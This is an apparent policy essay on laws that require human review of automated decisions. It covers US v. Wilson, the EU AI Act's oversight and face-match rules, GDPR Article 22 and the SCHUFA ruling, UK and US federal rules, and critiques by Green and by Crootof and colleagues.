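Human review of child abuse reports can also determine whether the evidence is usable in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software found that four images attached to Luke Wilson's email had the same hashes as images that Google employees had previously classified as child abuse. Google reported the files to NCMEC automatically, without anyone at the company opening them. An investigator in San Diego received the report, opened the files without a warrant, and used what they showed to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

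The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but not private companies. If a company has already searched something, police can generally repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they don't go beyond it. The government argued that the investigator who opened Wilson's files had only confirmed what Google already knew. The federal appeals court that covers California held that opening them was an unlawful search and overturned his federal conviction. The court reasoned that Google knew the files matched earlier ones, but no Google employee had looked at Wilson's copies, and the investigator learned exactly what was in them.

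If an employee had opened the four files first, the investigator could probably have looked at them without a warrant. This is strange if human review is meant to ensure accuracy, because a hash match is very reliable and a person who opens the file adds little certainty. Another federal appeals court had upheld a similar search in *United States v. Miller* (2020) because the match made it virtually certain what the file would show. But the rule in *Wilson* also protects people from less reliable software. Without it, police could open private files based on a classifier's guess about a new image, which is much weaker evidence than a hash match.

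Investigators can avoid the problem by getting a warrant before they open the files, and a reliable hash match should normally give them probable cause. Getting a warrant takes more time, but then no employee has to look at the image just to make it usable as evidence.

*Wilson* probably matters less for violent conversations, because OpenAI's staff read them before deciding on a referral. Police who read the same messages see nothing that the company had not already seen. To get the rest of the account, government agencies need valid legal process, such as a warrant, under OpenAI's policy, unless the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency. Governments made 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. A reviewer who refers a user should record exactly which messages they read, because a court may later need to know where the company's search ended and the government's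 began.

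## Laws that require a human decision

In *United States v. Wilson*, the outcome depended on whether anyone at Google had looked at the files. Other laws let an organisation use software to flag or score people but require a human to make the decision or check it first. The most detailed of these is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes software that identifies people at a distance by their faces.

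### What reviewers must be able to do

The Act splits responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
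- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual because statutes seldom name a psychological effect, and it allows for the possibility that a person with the power to disagree may not use it. But awareness is a weak remedy. In face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues, telling people that a system was only 70% accurate made no significant difference to how they handled its mistakes. A provider might still try to satisfy this part of the article with a warning in the manual. The article doesn't mention the opposite problem, where people override a system when it is right.

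The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Enough time to do the work could count as support, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A police force with 19 hours of alerts to check and 12 hours of reviewers' time would therefore not clearly be breaking the law.

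Some of the systems in earlier sections may not be covered. Annex III doesn't clearly include gun detectors in schools or a chatbot company's scans for violent conversations.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually without their taking part. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be is exempt.

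The two-person rule applies to policing, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national legislators consider it disproportionate there and pass an exemption. Where they do, a shop would still need two people to confirm a match before turning a customer away, but the police could arrest the same customer after one person had checked it.

The exception is reasonable in live use, where an officer has only moments to act but can ask for the person's name. It is much harder to justify for searches of recorded footage. In the Kentucky case, months passed before the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio, so a second reviewer would not have delayed it. A national law could exempt only live use, though Article 14 doesn't require that distinction.

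Even where it applies in full, the rule also protects people less than it seems to. Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer, and it doesn't require either of them to look at anything except the two faces. Under a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, one of the two can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. Since different people tend to see a likeness between the same pairs of strangers, the second check will miss many of the same errors as the first. A second check would probably not have helped Jason Killinger in Reno, where the casino's staff and then a police officer both accepted the match.

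### Arrests after a later face search

Article 26(10) covers police searches of recorded images, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. To search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, police need permission from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can start the search first and request permission within 48 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

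But police don't need permission for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if it rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Most of the American searches that led to wrongful arrests would fit this exception, because detectives had footage of the culprit but no name. Police would not have needed a judge's approval for the search that led to Osorio.

The same paragraph also bars police from taking any decision with "an adverse legal effect on a person" based solely on the output of such a search. This rule would have mattered more in his case, since an arrest surely has that effect. Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, contains a similar rule for live face recognition. It allows police to use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime.

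The rule's effect depends largely on how courts interpret "solely". The detective in Osorio's case compared two photographs before he applied for a warrant, and the one in Angela Lipps's case looked at her social media pages. If either step counts as a further basis for the decision, the rule would not have prevented the arrest in that case. A court could instead require evidence independent of the match, as a federal judge did for probable cause in Osorio's lawsuit. That would be the better reading, because detectives nearly always look at the picture, and the rule would hardly ever apply if a glance counted as a further basis. Detroit's settlement avoids the problem by explicitly requiring independent evidence.

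Police will also have to record each search in the case file and report every year to regulators on their use of the technology. These reports should include the number of searches, which is often hard to find in the United States. The Act doesn't require the reports to include how many arrests followed or how many of those arrests were mistakes.

### When the European duties apply

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a month before that date. The EU said it did so because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The new start date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, which also appears in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

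Systems already in use get longer, and some may never have to comply.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III system first sold or used on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Older system used by a private company | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Older system intended for public authorities, such as police | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as the Schengen Information System, in place before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

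The last date comes from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text. For private companies, whether these duties apply depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale. A casino could therefore install a face recognition system in 2029 and have none of these duties if the provider first sold that model in 2027 and hasn't significantly changed the design. This gives providers a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a better screen would help reviewers catch more errors.

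The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no changes to the wording of Articles 14 and 26. It does list a change that weakens Article 4, which already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

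### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the European General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A separate directive puts similar limits on police.

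The obvious way to evade a law that requires a human decision is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. To prevent this, European regulators' guidance requires human involvement to be more than "a token gesture". But guidance of this kind covers only the person who makes the final decision, who may work for a different organisation from the one that produced the score.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on that situation in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation. It took the legal view that the bank, rather than SCHUFA, had made the decision.

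The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court also pointed out that there would otherwise be a gap in people's legal protection, because the agency could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank, which had, wouldn't know how the agency calculated the score.

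After this ruling, the test is how much the final decision depended on the score, even if a human made that decision. If a European company ran a shared watchlist and shops excluded nearly everyone it flagged, a court might treat the company's alert as the decision. That would extend *SCHUFA* beyond credit, and the company could reply that its own staff check each match. The Dane County bail commissioners would be much more likely to pass such a test because they often departed from the tool's recommendation.

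Measuring dependence by how often people agree with the system has the same weakness as the override rate and would penalise accurate systems. A perfect reviewer of the Met's live alerts would have accepted 99.5% of them, while a reviewer who approved everything without looking would have accepted 100%.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22, on automated decisions, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful in particular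 cases.

The Act writes into law an idea that was previously in guidance. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office told organisations that a decision remains automated if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. In 2025 it announced that it would rewrite its guidance to fit the new law.

In other respects, the Act is more permissive than the European rule. Organisations can now make many significant decisions without human involvement, as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, including face templates used to identify someone. Police have parallel rules, but can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

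The exclusion of Danielle Horan, the shopper wrongly accused of taking toilet rolls, would probably count as a human decision under the test, because Facewatch's reviewers and the shop's staff are both supposed to assess a match. The error was in the original accusation, which the test doesn't require anybody to re-examine.

### Federal agencies in the United States

The United States has no equivalent national law, but the White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely impact and monitor how they perform. They must also train and assess the staff who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review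 and a chance to appeal.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede the agency's work. The memorandum doesn't bind city police, casinos or schools, so it wouldn't have applied to those in the American cases described earlier. It is an instruction from the executive branch, not a statute, so a future president could replace it, just as it replaced a memorandum the previous administration had issued a year before.

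### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

All these rules rest on the assumption that people can catch a system's mistakes if the law gives them the chance. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and argued that this assumption is mostly false. Twenty of the policies restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without precisely defining "meaningful".

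Green identified three conditions in these policies and compared them with research. Reviewers are supposed to be able to override the system, but people's overrides tend to make decisions worse. Reviewers are supposed to understand the system, but explanations can make them trust its wrong answers more. And they are supposed to weigh all the evidence without relying on the output, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Green also thinks it is unreasonable for agencies to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

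The more serious charge is that oversight rules do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to buy and by putting the blame on the person who used it when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, their chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a horrible investigation. The chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detectives could have done better but holds the police leaders and vendors who put the system into use more responsible.

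Green would require an agency to justify a system in writing before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval.

The evidence on bail supports much of this, since most judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse when they overrode the algorithm. Face matching fits less well, because the volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues caught most of the false matches, though far from all. Green also argues that officials should improve or stop using an algorithm that they don't trust without frequent overrides. This is persuasive for a bail score that recommends a decision, but not for alerts about rare targets, because many of those alerts will be false however good the software is.

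Clyde (2021) raises a related objection in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, arguing that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly could make the decisions without the software. That may be true of a system that decides every case, such as one that sorts benefit claims, but it is wrong about systems that discard nearly everything. The Met's cameras scanned three million faces in a year, and officers had to look at about 2,000 of them.

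### Deciding what the reviewer is for

Green's argument mainly concerns reviewers meant to catch errors, but a legislature may want a human for other reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that a human might play. Besides correcting errors, the reviewer might explain a decision to the person affected, treat that person with dignity, take responsibility for the result or slow the process down. Lawmakers rarely specify which of these roles they want filled, and unless they do, nobody can test whether adding a human worked.

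These roles require different arrangements. A reviewer who corrects face matches needs information the software lacked. If review is meant to slow police down so that they search for fewer people, the delay is useful even when the reviewer never finds a mistake. Someone who must give reasons needs to understand the output, and someone who will take the blame should have real power over the decision and enough time to make it. The purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and almost any of these roles could serve that purpose.

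Crootof and colleagues also warn against adding a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. In one example, American doctors have to consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids. They can overrule it, but they risk prosecution for overprescribing if they do. A school safety officer reviewing a gun alert may face similar pressure, because dismissing one real gun would be much worse for the officer than passing on a hundred false alarms. A legal right to override, like the one in Article 14, doesn't remove that pressure.

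In 2023 Crootof and colleagues cited a draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid, because it made providers design for oversight but did not require the organisations using a system to train their reviewers or give them authority. Article 26 of the final Act adds those requirements. They also objected that nothing made these organisations plan reviewers' working hours to prevent fatigue, and the final Act still does not require this.

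### What review still achieves

The best argument for still requiring a human decision comes from Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. In many cases the software sent the questionnaire, made the finding and started taking money from wages and tax refunds with no human involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human had reviewed the case. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

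If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike and the reviewers upheld every correct fraud finding, they must have stopped about 94% of the false accusations. The agency didn't assign cases at random, though, so the groups may have differed. A process that wrongly accuses people 44% of the time is still terrible, and Green could reasonably argue that the state should have scrapped the software. But review still helped the people it cleared, and a legislature often can't count on an agency to scrap a bad system promptly.

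A human decision also gives the injured person somebody to hold responsible. Osorio could sue a particular detective because he had signed the complaint. If software had applied for the warrant by itself, Osorio would have had to work out whether to sue the city, the vendor or nobody. Green's worry about scapegoats is fair, but suing the officer doesn't have to excuse the leaders. Killinger is suing both the officer and the city of Reno.

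### Time, evidence and measurement

Whether these benefits materialise depends on how long the reviewer has, what evidence the action requires, and whether anyone checks that the reviews work.

| Law | Sets the reviewer's time? | Sets an evidence threshold? | Requires measurement of reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, only "necessary support" | In part: two people must confirm a remote face match, and police need more than a later match | No, though deployers must monitor the system and keep logs for at least six months |
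| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No | No | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | No | In part: agencies must monitor systems, and train and assess operators |

Legislators have good reason not to set a fixed review time in law. Six minutes might suit a face match but would be far too long for a possible gun. A law could instead require organisations to report how many cases they reviewed and how many staff hours they spent, so that anyone could calculate the average time per case. Europe may not need new legislation for this. The 2026 amendments added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and the Commission could use them to explain what "necessary support" means for a reviewer with a queue of cases.

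The evidence threshold is easier to legislate because the rule can depend on the action rather than the technology. The AI Act prohibits arrests based only on a retrospective face match, but it doesn't specify what other evidence police need. A one-sentence rule could require evidence that doesn't derive from the match.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button and that the reviewer attended a course, but a reviewer who accepts every false match could still pass that inspection.

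Full experiments would be too much for a corner shop with one camera, but the provider could run them once for each product and share the results with every buyer. A police force could also test its own reviewers with planted errors, which would be a small burden for an organisation that relies on those reviewers to prevent wrongful arrests.
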